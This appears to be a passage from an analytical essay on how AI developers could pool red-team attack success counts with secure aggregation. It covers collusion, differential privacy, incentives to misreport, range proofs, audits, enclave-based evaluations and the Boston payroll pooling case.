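Sharing each mask among too many participants can lower this limit. *The Capacity of Collusion-Resilient Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Groupwise Keys* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when each mask is shared by a group of *G* participants, no protocol works if *G* is *K* − *T* or more, where *K* is the number of participants and *T* is the number of accomplices. Pairwise masks, where *G* is 2, still allow *K* − 3 accomplices. But if each mask were shared by three of the four developers, every group of three would include a given developer or their single accomplice. Together, the two would hold every mask and could read the other developers' results.

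Collusion can happen through a shared adviser, without a conspiracy between companies. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, discusses four mining companies in one region and describes it as rather unlikely that three would gang up on the fourth. A financial adviser who works for three of them is a more realistic threat, since the adviser already knows their figures. The equivalent here would be a red-teaming contractor that A, B and C all hire.

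### What one rival or an outsider can work out

Without any help, B can subtract its own 30 successes from the total of 140 and learn that D had at most 110, which is 21% above D's true count.

Statistical offices test for this with the *p*% rule, which marks a total as unsafe if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contribution to within *p* percent. The total of 140 would narrowly pass with *p* set at 20 and fail with *p* set at 25. An office can apply the rule only because it sees every contribution. Nobody does in a pool that uses masks, so the developers would have to run a secure comparison before releasing the total. Refusing to publish would also reveal information, since it would suggest that one developer's count was much larger than the others.

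Outsiders can work out one developer's result from what the others publish. AI developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report that describes the model and its safety tests. If the cards for A, B and C give rates of 1.2%, 3.0% and 1.4% on the pool's test, along with the number of attempts, anyone can subtract their counts from the total to get D's count of 91. Rounding the rates to whole percentages would help only a little, because outsiders could still work out that D's count was between 85 and 107 and its rate between 5.7% and 7.1%.

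This works only if the cards report results from the same test the pool uses, and companies' tests usually differ. But a pool needs a common test to produce a meaningful total, and adopting one makes this leak worse. A also has a good reason to publish, because 1.2% looks impressive. The pool could forbid members to publish their own results on the common test, but a safety project that made its members disclose less would be hard to defend.

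Some totals reveal every developer's count. If the joint total is zero, all four counts are zero. Nobody would mind in that case, but Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy describe an unwelcome one in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*, in which 100 firms report what share of their computers have the latest security patch. An average of 0% would reveal that no firm had patched any of its computers, whereas an average of 50% could come from many different sets of answers. Firms outside the survey would probably suffer too, because customers would assume that they were just as careless.

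### Comparing one round with the next

If D sits out the next quarter and the other counts stay the same, the total falls from 140 to 49, and anyone who sees both totals can work out that D's count was 91. The total number of attempts falls from 4,000 to 2,500, so they can also work out that D made 1,500 attempts, and from that its rate.

The other counts don't have to stay exactly the same. If A, B and C have 15, 26 and 10 successes in the second quarter, they sum to 51 and the estimate for D is 89, or 5.9% instead of 6.1%.

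*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) points out that secrecy proofs usually cover a single round. In federated learning, a server often picks a random set of phones each round. If the phones' updates barely change between rounds, the server can treat the totals as simultaneous equations and solve for the individual updates. The paper shows that random selection can expose every user after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of users.

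Four developers could reveal their individual counts within a year if each misses a different quarter and the counts don't change. In this example, the four totals are 128 without A, 110 without B, 133 without C and 49 without D. Each developer appears in three of them, so the full total is (128 + 110 + 133 + 49)/3 = 140. Subtracting each quarter's total from 140 gives 12 for A, 30 for B, 7 for C and 91 for D.

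The remedy proposed by So and colleagues is to put users in fixed batches that always take part together, so that the server can never isolate anything smaller than a batch. This works against a server that has no input of its own, but not among four rivals. If C and D form a batch and both stay away, the total falls by 98, and C can subtract its own 7 to find that D's input is 91.

A pool of four developers is better off publishing a total only when all four report. If one developer quits for good, comparing the old and new totals could still reveal its result. The remaining three could prevent this by changing the test when it leaves, so that the two totals measure different things, but they could then no longer compare one year with the next.

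### Each extra total narrows the possibilities

The chi-square test for whether the developers' rates differ needed one more total, the sum of each developer's squared success count divided by its number of attempts. This total, 6.6627, reveals far more information than it appears to.

Suppose A and B collude and know how many attempts C and D made. They subtract their own contributions, 0.144 and 0.9, and are left with two equations for the other two counts, *c* and *d*:

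*c* + *d* = 98

*c*²/500 + *d*²/1,500 = 5.6187.

Only two pairs of whole numbers fit. Either C had 7 and D had 91, which gives D the high rate at 6.1%, or C had 42 and D had 56, which gives C the high rate at 8.4%. A and B might well find out which pair is right by spending an afternoon attacking the two models. Without the extra total, they would have had 99 pairs to choose from.

A can narrow down the other three counts alone. It knows that they add up to 128, and 8,385 sets of whole numbers have that sum. Only eight of those sets also fit the second total, and in three of the eight, D's count is 91 or 92.

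Overlapping publications have the same effect. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) gives the example of two tables, one covering ages 15 to 19 and the other ages 15 to 18, which together reveal the figures for 19-year-olds. If a European pool of A, B and C and a worldwide pool of all four ran the same test, their totals would together reveal D's count, even if each pool followed its own rules.

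### An attack on a working system

Magrefty's master's thesis, *Advancing SCRAM* (2024), shows that these leaks can affect a real pool. Magrefty studied an MIT platform on which firms combine confidential data about cyber risk. The platform's cryptography keeps each firm's participation and data confidential and prevents anyone from decrypting the results without the firms' permission, but it does not limit what those results reveal.

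Magrefty tested the results with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value a quantity can take under linear constraints. An attacker can treat each published total as a constraint and calculate the range in which one firm's number must lie. Magrefty concluded that the platform's totals revealed sensitive information about individual firms.

The histogram of the four developers' rates shows how such an attack could work. It has two rates below 2%, one between 2% and 4%, and one above 6%. B's own rate is 3.0%, so B knows it is the one in the middle. The other three developers have 110 successes between them. If B has reason to think that D's model is the weakest, it can place D in the top bin, which means D has more than 90 successes and at most 110. B can then infer that D's rate is between 6.1% and 7.3%.

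Magrefty found existing privacy techniques inadequate for small datasets and proposed two new ones. The first turns each whole number into yes-or-no questions and applies randomised response, in which people sometimes answer falsely at random so that nobody can hold any one answer against them. In a simple version, each developer answers "Is your rate above 5%?" truthfully with probability three-quarters and falsely otherwise. If *Y* of the four say yes, the best estimate of the true number is 2*Y* − 2. This can give −2, 0, 2, 4 or 6, but never the right answer, which is 1. The typical error is about 1.7 developers out of four. With 100 developers it would be about nine, which might be tolerable.

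The second technique groups similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster. This keeps the general shape of the data, but here there are only four values to cluster. D's 91 is so far from the rest that it would naturally be alone in its cluster, and the summary would reveal D's count. If every cluster had to have two members, B and D would share one with an average of 60.5, and B could double that and subtract its own 30 to get D's 91.

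Magrefty judged that both techniques balance privacy against usefulness in small datasets. The examples here apply the simplest versions to only four developers, so they don't refute that judgment, but they suggest that four is too few even for methods designed for small groups. Pence (2022), in *Beyond Cryptography*, had already looked for an alternative to differential privacy on the same platform, because the platform had few contributors and they could tolerate little noise.

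### Hiding a developer with noise

Differential privacy is the standard way to limit what a published total reveals. It adds enough random noise that changing any one contribution changes the probability of any given output by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Clark and colleagues note that many people consider an ε of 1 to be strong protection. At that value, the probability can change by a factor of up to about 2.7.

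A common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × *S*/ε, where *S* is the most that one contribution could change the total. *S*, and therefore the amount of noise, depends on whether "one contribution" means a single test result or everything a developer submits.

| What the noise hides (ε = 1) | *S* | Typical error in the total | Typical error in the joint rate |
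|---|---|---|---|
| One test result | 1 | 1.4 | 0.04 percentage points |
| One developer, with counts capped at 100 | 100 | 141 | 3.5 percentage points |
| One developer, with counts capped at 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,121 | 53 percentage points |

The noise in the first row barely affects the joint rate, but it also gives D almost no protection, because it hides only one attack attempt and D needs to hide how many attempts succeeded. The noise is within 3 of zero 95% of the time, so A, B and C could subtract their 49 from the total and narrow D's rate to between about 5.9% and 6.3%.

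The noise in the second row would hide D properly, but it is as large as the total. The published number of successful attacks would have roughly a one in eight chance of being negative. Even this much noise assumes that the developers happened to choose a cap just above D's count. They have to choose it without looking at the data, and the only cap certain to be high enough is 1,500, the most successes D could have had.

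A lower cap would reduce the noise but distort the total. With a cap of 50, D would enter 50 instead of 91, and the joint rate would fall to 2.5% before anyone added noise. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the same dilemma in economic statistics, where one hospital or large shop may account for most of the jobs in a rural area.

A larger ε doesn't solve the problem. At ε = 10, with a cap of 100, the typical error falls to 14, but D's count can now change the probability of a given published total by a factor of up to about 22,000. A, B and C could usually place D's count between about 60 and 120, which is enough to show that D's rate was well above theirs. Privacy losses also add up, so four quarterly reports at ε = 1 could amount to ε = 4 over the year.

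The second row also assumes that someone adds the noise once, to the total. If each developer instead adds a share of the noise before masking, A, B and C can collude and subtract their own shares, leaving only D's. To protect against that, each developer has to add the full amount of noise, which doubles the typical error from 141 to 283.

More developers would help, because the noise stays the same size while the total grows. If each developer made 1,000 attempts and the cap stayed at 100, the pool would need about 40 developers to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the 3.5% joint rate.

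Statisticians have faced this problem with business data. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, argue that enough noise to hide one employee is too little to protect a business, while enough to hide Disneyland Resort, with about 36,000 employees, would make the region's statistics meaningless. They propose making each value hard to distinguish only from nearby values, within a range that widens in proportion to the value's square root.

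At one setting they discuss, the range for D's 91 would be about 82 to 101. One way to meet their definition is to take the square root of the total, add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and square the result. The typical error in the 140 would then be about 12, or 0.3 percentage points in the joint rate. The noisy total would be accurate enough to be useful, but it would leave no doubt that D did badly.

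This trade-off is reasonable for Disneyland, which publishes its approximate size anyway. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) justifies weaker protection for large firms on the grounds that they often have to disclose such figures and so have less to lose. In a pool of safety results, however, the outlier is the developer with the worst record, and that developer has the most to lose from disclosure.

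### Rules for a small pool

The simplest rule is a minimum group size. Statistical offices usually require at least three contributors, which stops any one of them from finding another's number exactly. Four developers meet this minimum, but three of them could still collude to find the fourth's number. A coordinator who had invented the other three could also find it, a danger that Gilbert (2022) also stresses in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*.

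The pool could publish a band instead of an exact figure, for instance "between 3% and 4%". Outsiders would learn less, though anyone who knew the counts of A, B and C could still place D's rate between about 4.7% and 7.4%. But a band doesn't hide the exact total from the coordinator, or from any developer that receives all the masked counts, because they have to compute that total before anyone can round it.

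Developers can avoid this by rounding their own counts before masking them. If they round to the nearest 50, they enter 0, 50, 0 and 100, and the total is 150 instead of 140. A, B and C can then learn only that D had between 75 and 124 successes. Rounding to the nearest 200 would hide D's count completely, but all four developers would enter 0.

Publishing fewer totals has smaller drawbacks. The developers could release the joint rate once a year, leave out the histogram and the chi-square total, and agree never to take part in an overlapping pool. Combined with fixed membership, this would stop outsiders from comparing rounds, and a single rival would learn little more than an upper limit on D's count. Three colluding developers could still work out D's count, as could anyone able to read the other three results in system cards.

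Recruiting more developers makes subtraction harder, but it also changes what the total measures. Suppose 16 small companies join, each with three successes in 500 attempts. Finding D's count by subtraction would require the counts of 19 companies instead of three, and the upper limit B could place on D's count would rise from 110 to 158. But the joint rate would fall from 3.5% to 1.6%, and two-thirds of the attempts would be on the newcomers' models.

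## Whether developers would report true numbers

Suppose B enters 0 successful attacks instead of 30. The masks hide B's false entry, and everyone sees a total of 110 and a joint rate of 2.75%. B can add back its 30 to get 140, so it is the only developer that knows the real rate is 3.5%.

*Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis* (Kantarcioglu and Jiang, 2013) describes a general problem with methods that reveal only the final result. Nobody can verify that the private inputs are true, so the parties need an incentive to be honest.

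Developers could also lie about how many attempts they made. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) studies firms that pool datasets through a central body, and finds that a firm may gain by under-reporting how much data it has, since this can hurt its rivals much more than itself. The model assumes that no firm can over-report, because each has to hand over a copy of its data. Developers in a masked pool hand over no such copy, so D could claim 15,000 attempts instead of 1,500, and the joint rate would fall to 140 in 17,500, or 0.8%. The pool can prevent this particular lie by fixing the number of attempts in advance.

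### Why sums invite lying

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, ask when self-interested parties will give true inputs to a joint calculation. In their model, each party wants above all to learn the right answer. It would also like the others to get the answer wrong, but would never accept a wrong answer itself to achieve this. Their example is a group of biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish it, but would prefer to be the sole author. A function is non-cooperatively computable if no party can do better by lying when all the others tell the truth.

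Suppose A, B and C each hold a yes or a no, and they want to know whether the number of yeses is even. If only B lies, the announced answer is always wrong. B can get the right answer by reversing the announced one, but A and C don't know to do this.

Now suppose A, B and C want to know whether most of them hold a yes. B holds a yes, says no, and hears that most of them hold a no. If A and C both hold a no, that answer is right. If one of them holds a yes, B's lie has made the answer wrong. B can't tell which is the case, so by lying it has lost what it wanted most, which was to know the true answer.

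Shoham and Tennenholtz identify two kinds of function that invite lying. In the first, which they call reversible, some party can always tell what the answer would have been had it given the other input. In the second, one party's input can settle the answer. An example is "Has any developer seen this catastrophic failure?" If D has seen it, D knows that the answer is yes whatever the others say, so it can say no and lose nothing. For yes-or-no inputs and answers, Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that truth-telling is stable if and only if the function is of neither kind.

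Their theorems don't cover sums of whole numbers, but a liar can correct a sum just as easily:

true total = announced total + (true input − false input).

For B, the corrected total is 110 + (30 − 0) = 140. *Models for Privacy-Preserving Collaboration* (Jiang 2007) gives the equivalent formula for an average of two numbers. B can use the same method to correct every total the pool publishes, and then recalculate any statistic that depends on those totals.

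More powerful cryptography doesn't necessarily stop developers from reporting false numbers. Developers could use secure comparison to find the highest of their four rates, but if D enters 0% instead of its true 6.1%, the announced maximum is B's 3.0%. D still learns the true maximum, because it knows its own rate is higher than 3.0%.

McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, add two more motives: keeping one's own input private and discovering other people's. They consider all 24 rankings of the four motives for yes-or-no functions with independent inputs. Reversible functions fail under every ranking, and every function fails if the parties care more about misleading others than about learning the answer.

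These results show that B can lie and still learn the true answer, but not that B would want to. Being the only company to know the industry's real attack success rate is worth much less than being the only one to know a genome. A more likely reason for a developer to lie is what other people will do with the published figure, and these models leave that motive out.

### Hiding the number of attempts

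B can correct the joint rate only if it knows how many attempts the pool made. If the pool announced only a rate of 2.75%, the true rate would be 3.5% with 4,000 attempts but 3.05% with 10,000. Gafni and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Long-term Data Sharing under Exclusivity Attacks*, attribute this point to Kantarcioglu and Jiang, who proved that the parties' incentive to lie when computing an average depends on whether they know the number of data points.

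A pool that uses only masks can't hide the total number of attempts, because the developers calculate the rate by dividing one total by the other. They would need a more demanding form of secure computation to do the division without revealing either total.

Gafni and Tennenholtz show that even this protection fails if a firm can report twice. Suppose A, C and D have reported 110 successes in 3,000 attempts, and the pool announces an updated rate after every report. B, whose true result is 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, reports no successes in 500 attempts, and the rate becomes 3.14%. It then reports no successes in another 500, and the rate falls to 2.75%. B can work out the others' totals from the two unrounded rates. It adds its true result and gets a pooled rate of 3.5%, while everyone else believes it is 2.75%.

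Four well-known companies could enforce a rule against second reports, but the rule wouldn't help on an open platform, where one firm can pose as several. Gafni and Tennenholtz found that linear regression and one clustering method were vulnerable to this kind of attack when firms could report at any time, but not when they reported only at set times. Set reporting times don't protect a plain sum with a known number of attempts, because a single false report is enough for the attack.

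They also argue that long-term sharing discourages lying, since a firm that adds false data to a shared dataset spoils results it will need later. This deterrent is weaker for a pool that starts a new count every quarter, because B's false 0 doesn't carry over into the next total, and B can correct the current one by adding its true count.

### Paying for honesty

Shoham and Tennenholtz also consider small payments from the centre that collects the inputs. If the inputs are independent, payments can't make truth-telling stable for a reversible function. If they are correlated, suitable payments can make it stable for any yes-or-no function, because each party's report is then evidence of what the others should be reporting. Developers' results are probably correlated, since the same jailbreaks often work on several models.

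In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) design payments to encourage honest reporting among rivals who want to estimate an average. Each player gains when its own estimate improves and when the others' estimates get worse. Without payments, the game has no equilibrium in which every player limits how much it distorts its reports. As long as a player gives the others' reports any weight, the others gain by distorting their reports more.

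The proposed remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between a player's report and the average report. Each player's penalty is split equally among the other players. If the penalty is large enough, nobody gains by lying when everyone else is honest, and the expected payments cancel out. In simulations of two machine-learning tasks, recognising handwriting and judging the mood of tweets, players facing large enough penalties profited most by adding almost no noise.

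This remedy doesn't suit a masked pool. The penalties depend on each developer's report, which the masks hide. The developers could calculate the penalties with a more complex secure computation, but the size of D's payment would then reveal how far D's report was from the average.

The penalties would also fall on an honest developer with an unusual result. If all four developers entered their true rates, D would be the only one to pay more than it received, and A, B and C would share its money. If D entered 1.9% instead of 6.1%, it would make a small profit. Dorner and colleagues rule this out by assuming that players don't base their lies on outside guesses about the true average. But D could easily guess the average from last quarter's figures.

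The paper also offers a version without money, in which the server sends a noisier average to anyone whose report looks suspicious. A pool that publishes its total can't do this. A correction adds that the method can fail against a player that ignores the average and cares only about harming the others. A developer that cares only about the headline would have just as little to lose from a noisier average.

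*Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025) instead uses a form of differential privacy to limit how much any single report can change the result, and therefore how much a participant can gain by lying. But in a pool of four developers, the noise needed to hide one developer's whole contribution is about as large as the total of 140.

### Does privacy make people honest?

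Abbe and colleagues, who proposed the masked totals for banks, are more optimistic. They concede that nobody can guarantee truthful inputs, and they want regulators to keep using random examinations and severe penalties. But they expect banks to be more honest with masks than in ordinary disclosures. They think firms distort their figures mainly to protect secrets, and because masks already keep those secrets hidden, lying brings "no discernible benefits" and could ruin a firm's reputation.

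This argument is reasonable if the developers alone use the total. D would like to know how it compares with the rest of the industry, and has little to gain by spoiling the comparison. Abbe and colleagues also point out that the whole industry benefits from an early warning. Developers could similarly learn from an accurate joint rate that attackers were getting ahead of them.

The incentive to report true numbers is much weaker if regulators act on the total. Suppose a regulator announces that every developer will face costly new testing rules if the joint rate exceeds 3%. The true rate is 3.5%, but B can prevent the rules by entering 0. All four developers benefit, and nobody can blame B because nobody can tell who lied.

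Smaller lies would be enough. If each developer leaves out about a sixth of its successes, they enter 10, 25, 6 and 76, which total 117, or 2.9%. Each could do this by not counting answers that were only partly harmful. Gafni and Tennenholtz make a similar point about commercial data, which is messy enough to give firms a "reasonable justification" for altering what they share.

Masks remove one motive for lying, but they also remove most of the risk that a lie will be discovered and damage the developer's reputation. If D publicly claimed 9 successes in 1,500 attempts, a researcher with an account could attack D's model and find that the claim was far too low. If D enters the 9 in a pool, the researcher sees only a joint rate of 1.45%. To challenge that figure, they would have to test all four models, and they still couldn't show who had lied.

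Additive masks don't completely remove the motive to underreport. Developers A, B and C can still work together to find D's count by subtracting their own counts from the total, so D has a reason to enter a smaller number.

A developer could also gain from a high total. If A advertises its own rate of 1.2%, a high joint rate makes that figure look better. By entering 112 instead of 12, A could raise the joint rate to 6.0%, five times its own. Its choice would depend on whether it fears new rules more than it values the comparison.

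Privacy may do more to persuade companies to join than to make them report honestly. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) shows how adding noise to reports can induce competing firms to share information voluntarily. But in that model the reports are always the firms' real information plus noise, so the result doesn't show that firms would tell the truth.

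### Proving that a number is within limits

D could do more damage with a number that makes no sense. With a modulus of 10,000, an entry of 9,951 counts as −49. If D correctly guesses that the others have a total of 49 successes, it can enter 9,951 and make the joint total zero.

A range proof prevents this. It is a kind of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. D can use one to prove to the coordinator that its count is between 0 and 1,500.

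*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) adds range proofs to secure aggregation. Each participant first makes a commitment to its input, which hides the number but prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then proves that the committed number is within the limits and that its masked message contains the same number. The participants must also prove together that their masks cancel. Otherwise, D could commit to a true count of 91 and use a mask that was wrong by 50.

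A standard laptop can prove in less than 80 seconds that all 250,000 numbers in a list are within a 16-bit limit. The proofs increase the data that participants send by only about a tenth. A developer submitting two numbers would hardly notice the extra computation and data.

One version of the protocol stops if a proof fails. Another identifies the cheating party and leaves out its input, but the security proof for that version assumes that the coordinator follows the rules.

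Range proofs limit how much one participant can distort the result, which is often sufficient when the participants are phones. If 10,000 phones each add at most 1 to a count, a single liar can change the total by only 1. In a pool of four developers, D can still enter any count from 0 to 1,500, which can move the joint rate anywhere between 1.2% and 38.7%. B's false 0 also passes the range proof, since 0 is a possible count.

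### Commitments and audits

Commitments can make a later audit more effective. If D has committed to a count of 9, it can't tell an auditor that it entered 91. The auditor still needs records to compare with that count, so when D reports, it should also commit to the transcript and grade of each of its 1,500 attempts.

If D has relabelled 82 successful attacks as failures to lower its reported count from 91 to 9, an auditor who regrades 50 transcripts at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one of them. If the auditor examines one randomly chosen developer each quarter, D's chance of being caught is about 23%, so to deter this, a fine would have to be more than four times what D gains by lying.

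D could get around this by replacing the 82 transcripts with invented ones before committing to them. To detect that, the auditor would have to rerun some of the prompts. D could also run the whole test three times and commit only to the best set of results. A commitment shows that D hasn't changed its records since making it, but not that the records were complete or genuine.

The auditor also sees D's results. D may accept this, since AI developers already show government testers sensitive material that they wouldn't show competitors.

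### Scores signed by an outside evaluator

An outside evaluator could run the test and sign the result, so that D doesn't grade itself. D would then give the coordinator a zero-knowledge proof that the evaluator signed the number in D's commitment, without revealing that the number is 91.

This means trusting the evaluator instead of D, and the evaluator could make mistakes or be lenient with a paying customer. If the same evaluator tests all four models, it can also add up the results itself, and the masks hide nothing from it. Signed scores therefore make more sense if the developers use different evaluators, perhaps in different countries, that don't share results with each other.

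### Running the test inside an enclave

A developer can also run the evaluation in a secure enclave, the sealed hardware that Trask and colleagues used in their pilot. Google DeepMind announced the pilot in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the pilot's purpose to making sure a student hasn't seen the exam questions in advance.

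OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one, AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts.

The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore prompts were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

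Both sides upload their code and secret material, and the enclave runs no code until both have approved it. Either side can hide part of its code from the other. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave shuts down after releasing the result to the agreed recipients.

The enclave slows the computation by less than 5%, a figure that Trask and colleagues take from an Nvidia engineering blog. Their report gives neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so it is evidence that the method works but not about how safe the model is. They also describe several weaknesses:

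- Google's model relied on proprietary code that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything and accepted the risk.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and check that they get an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the report on which software the enclave was running.

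Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. The usual assumption that a cloud provider won't conspire with the chip manufacturer is less reassuring when an evaluator must hide its prompts from the cloud provider. A pool of rivals should rent its enclaves from a company outside the pool, but this could be difficult because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

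The 2024 trial with GPT-2 was much smaller and used only five rows of its biology dataset. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that proposing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The 2026 report likewise names legal agreements and code review, not computing power, as the main bottleneck.

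In a pool, each developer could put its model, the common prompts and an automatic grader into an enclave. A program there would count the successes, add the developer's mask and sign the masked count. Nobody at D could change 91 to 9. D would also never see the prompts, so it couldn't train its model on them, which would solve one of the main problems with a common test.

In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them outside the enclave, whereas a pool would need a grader that all the developers trusted to run unsupervised. The pilot also used one graphics processor and a fairly small model. Trask and colleagues say that the largest models will need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections, and they plan to explore this next.

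### Is it the model that people use?

An enclave can prove that a particular model produced a score, but not that the developer's customers use that model. D could submit a version trained to refuse almost everything and sell a more helpful one. The total would then be misleading even though every signature was valid. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* leaves this problem to future systems, which could include checks against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one. It also notes that, in the deployments so far, model owners could refuse any proposed question, and suggests that legislation could require them to cooperate with important research.

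As a check, the enclave could sign the score together with a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. D would also have to serve its customers from hardware that can prove which weights it is running, so that others could compare the two fingerprints. The developers would need to repeat the test whenever the weights changed, which might sometimes happen more often than the pool produces its quarterly figure.

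Matching weights wouldn't prove that the tested system is the one customers use, because a product also includes instructions to the model and filters that block dangerous requests or answers. D's model might fail 91 times in the enclave without its filters but far less often with them. If D included the filters in the test and later relaxed them for paying customers, the weights would still match but the score would no longer apply. The fingerprint would therefore have to cover the whole system that answers customers, including its settings.

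## What happened when other rivals pooled private data

Employers in Boston have pooled payroll data, large companies have pooled their losses from cyberattacks, and US airlines have pooled flight records, all without showing the data to each other. The employers and the companies used cryptography, while the airlines gave their records to an organisation they all trusted. None of them could prove that every input was true, but these cases show what persuaded lawyers to release data and what the participants got in return.

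### Payroll data in Boston

In the early 2010s the city of Boston wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay from employers' own payrolls. More than 50 of the city's biggest employers signed a pledge to contribute data, and then the project stalled. Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* reports that chief executives had signed, but their lawyers and human resources staff wouldn't let the data leave company servers. *PETs in Practice*, a case study for the Open Data Institute by Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), reports that employers feared sharing payroll data would expose them to legal and commercial risks.

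The organisations that might have held the data were afraid of lawsuits too. Bestavros, Lapets and Varia (2017), in *User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics*, recall that a major local university, originally enlisted to do the study, was unwilling to accept liability if the data was leaked or lost. The candidates in Boston didn't want the true numbers, whereas the usual argument for masks is that the participants can't find anyone they trust with them.

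Researchers at Boston University proposed a way to total employers' payroll figures without anyone else holding the individual figures. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes how the method divides the work between the university, which runs a server, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, the partnership of city and employers behind the study. Each employer adds its own random mask to its payroll figure and sends the masked figure to the university. It also sends the mask, encrypted so that only the council can read it. The university adds up the masked figures, the council adds up the masks, and the council subtracts the sum of the masks from the university's sum to get the total payroll.

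These masks don't have to cancel, so the employers don't need a dealer or any contact with each other. Suppose the four AI developers used this method and drew the masks 4821, 7390, 1156 and 2000. Their masked counts would be 4833, 7420, 1163 and 2091, which add up to 5507 mod 10,000. The masks add up to 5367 mod 10,000, and subtracting this from 5507 gives the total count, 140.

If D never reports, its count and its mask are both missing, so the other three still get a correct total of 49. If D notices a mistake, it can send a new count with a new mask at any time before the council computes the result. This flexibility requires everyone to trust the university and the council not to collude, because together they could unmask every entry. Lapets and colleagues argue that neither has a reason to collude, since both depend on their reputations and having the payroll data would expose them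 to lawsuits, the same liability that had blocked the study.

Some employers insisted that the university and the council sign non-disclosure agreements, even though the masked figures were meaningless on their own. Lapets and colleagues suggest that a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would have protected the employers better.

Persuading people took far longer than computing the totals. Bestavros and colleagues recall that the design drew on nearly two years of discussions with executives, lawyers, human resources staff and others, often with only a whiteboard or slides to explain the method. They rejected more powerful protocols partly because the people approving the release had to understand the protocol used. Himmelsbach and colleagues also found that the main burden was the time spent on adoption and on dealing with the people involved.

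About 40 employers took part in the first collection, in 2015. The later rounds were larger, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* and Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

| Round | Employers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 |
| 2019 | 123 | 140,000 |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 |
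| 2025 | 101 | 125,000 |

Another round took place in 2023. More than 200 employers had signed the pledge by the end of 2017, but only 114 submitted data that year.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council (2018) reported that in the 2017 round, women earned an average of $73,327 and men $97,062, or 76 cents to the dollar. With bonuses included, women earned 71 cents to the dollar. The council could also compare pay by type of job. Women in administrative support earned slightly more than men, while women in sales earned 63 cents to the dollar. According to Himmelsbach and colleagues, each employer also privately learns how it ranks against the others and can advertise a good result.

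The pay gap fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Boston University attributes this partly to more women in senior jobs and partly to a large fall in men's pay, which the data can't explain. One possible reason is that different employers took part. Membership in a voluntary pool can change every round, and the totals alone don't show whether pay changed or different employers contributed. Developers would have the same problem if D left their pool.

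### The Massachusetts state programme

A 2024 Massachusetts law extended the idea to the whole state. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 105E* (2024), most employers with at least 100 employees in the state must regularly file a copy of the workforce form they already send to the federal government. The Boston University team and the council analyse the forms. Their first report, Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025), drew on 3,014 forms from private and non-profit employers, covering more than 816,000 employees.

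Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* describes companies masking their pay totals, as in the city's study. The state's own reports describe a different process, in which employers submit PDF forms, some handwritten. Researchers keep the files on computers that never connect to the internet, in a room with controlled access, and use text-recognition software to read the numbers. The cryptography protects the data only during the analysis, so the state receives every employer's figures unmasked. The law keeps the forms out of the public record.

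The forms are also less sensitive than the Boston payrolls. Those from private employers contain no pay data, because the federal government stopped asking for it, although the law still calls them "wage data reports". The state programme is therefore evidence that the Boston team's work attracted political support, but it is not a second case of rivals masking confidential data before sharing it.

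Reading the forms did let the researchers check them. For the second report, the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026), they received 2,294 submissions from private and non-profit employers, extracted data from 1,962 and used 1,526. They found duplicates, wrong formats and forms that employers had filled in inconsistently. They compared the numbers in each table with its row and column totals, and corrected any discrepancy of more than 20 people by hand. Nobody could have made those corrections if the employers had masked every number.

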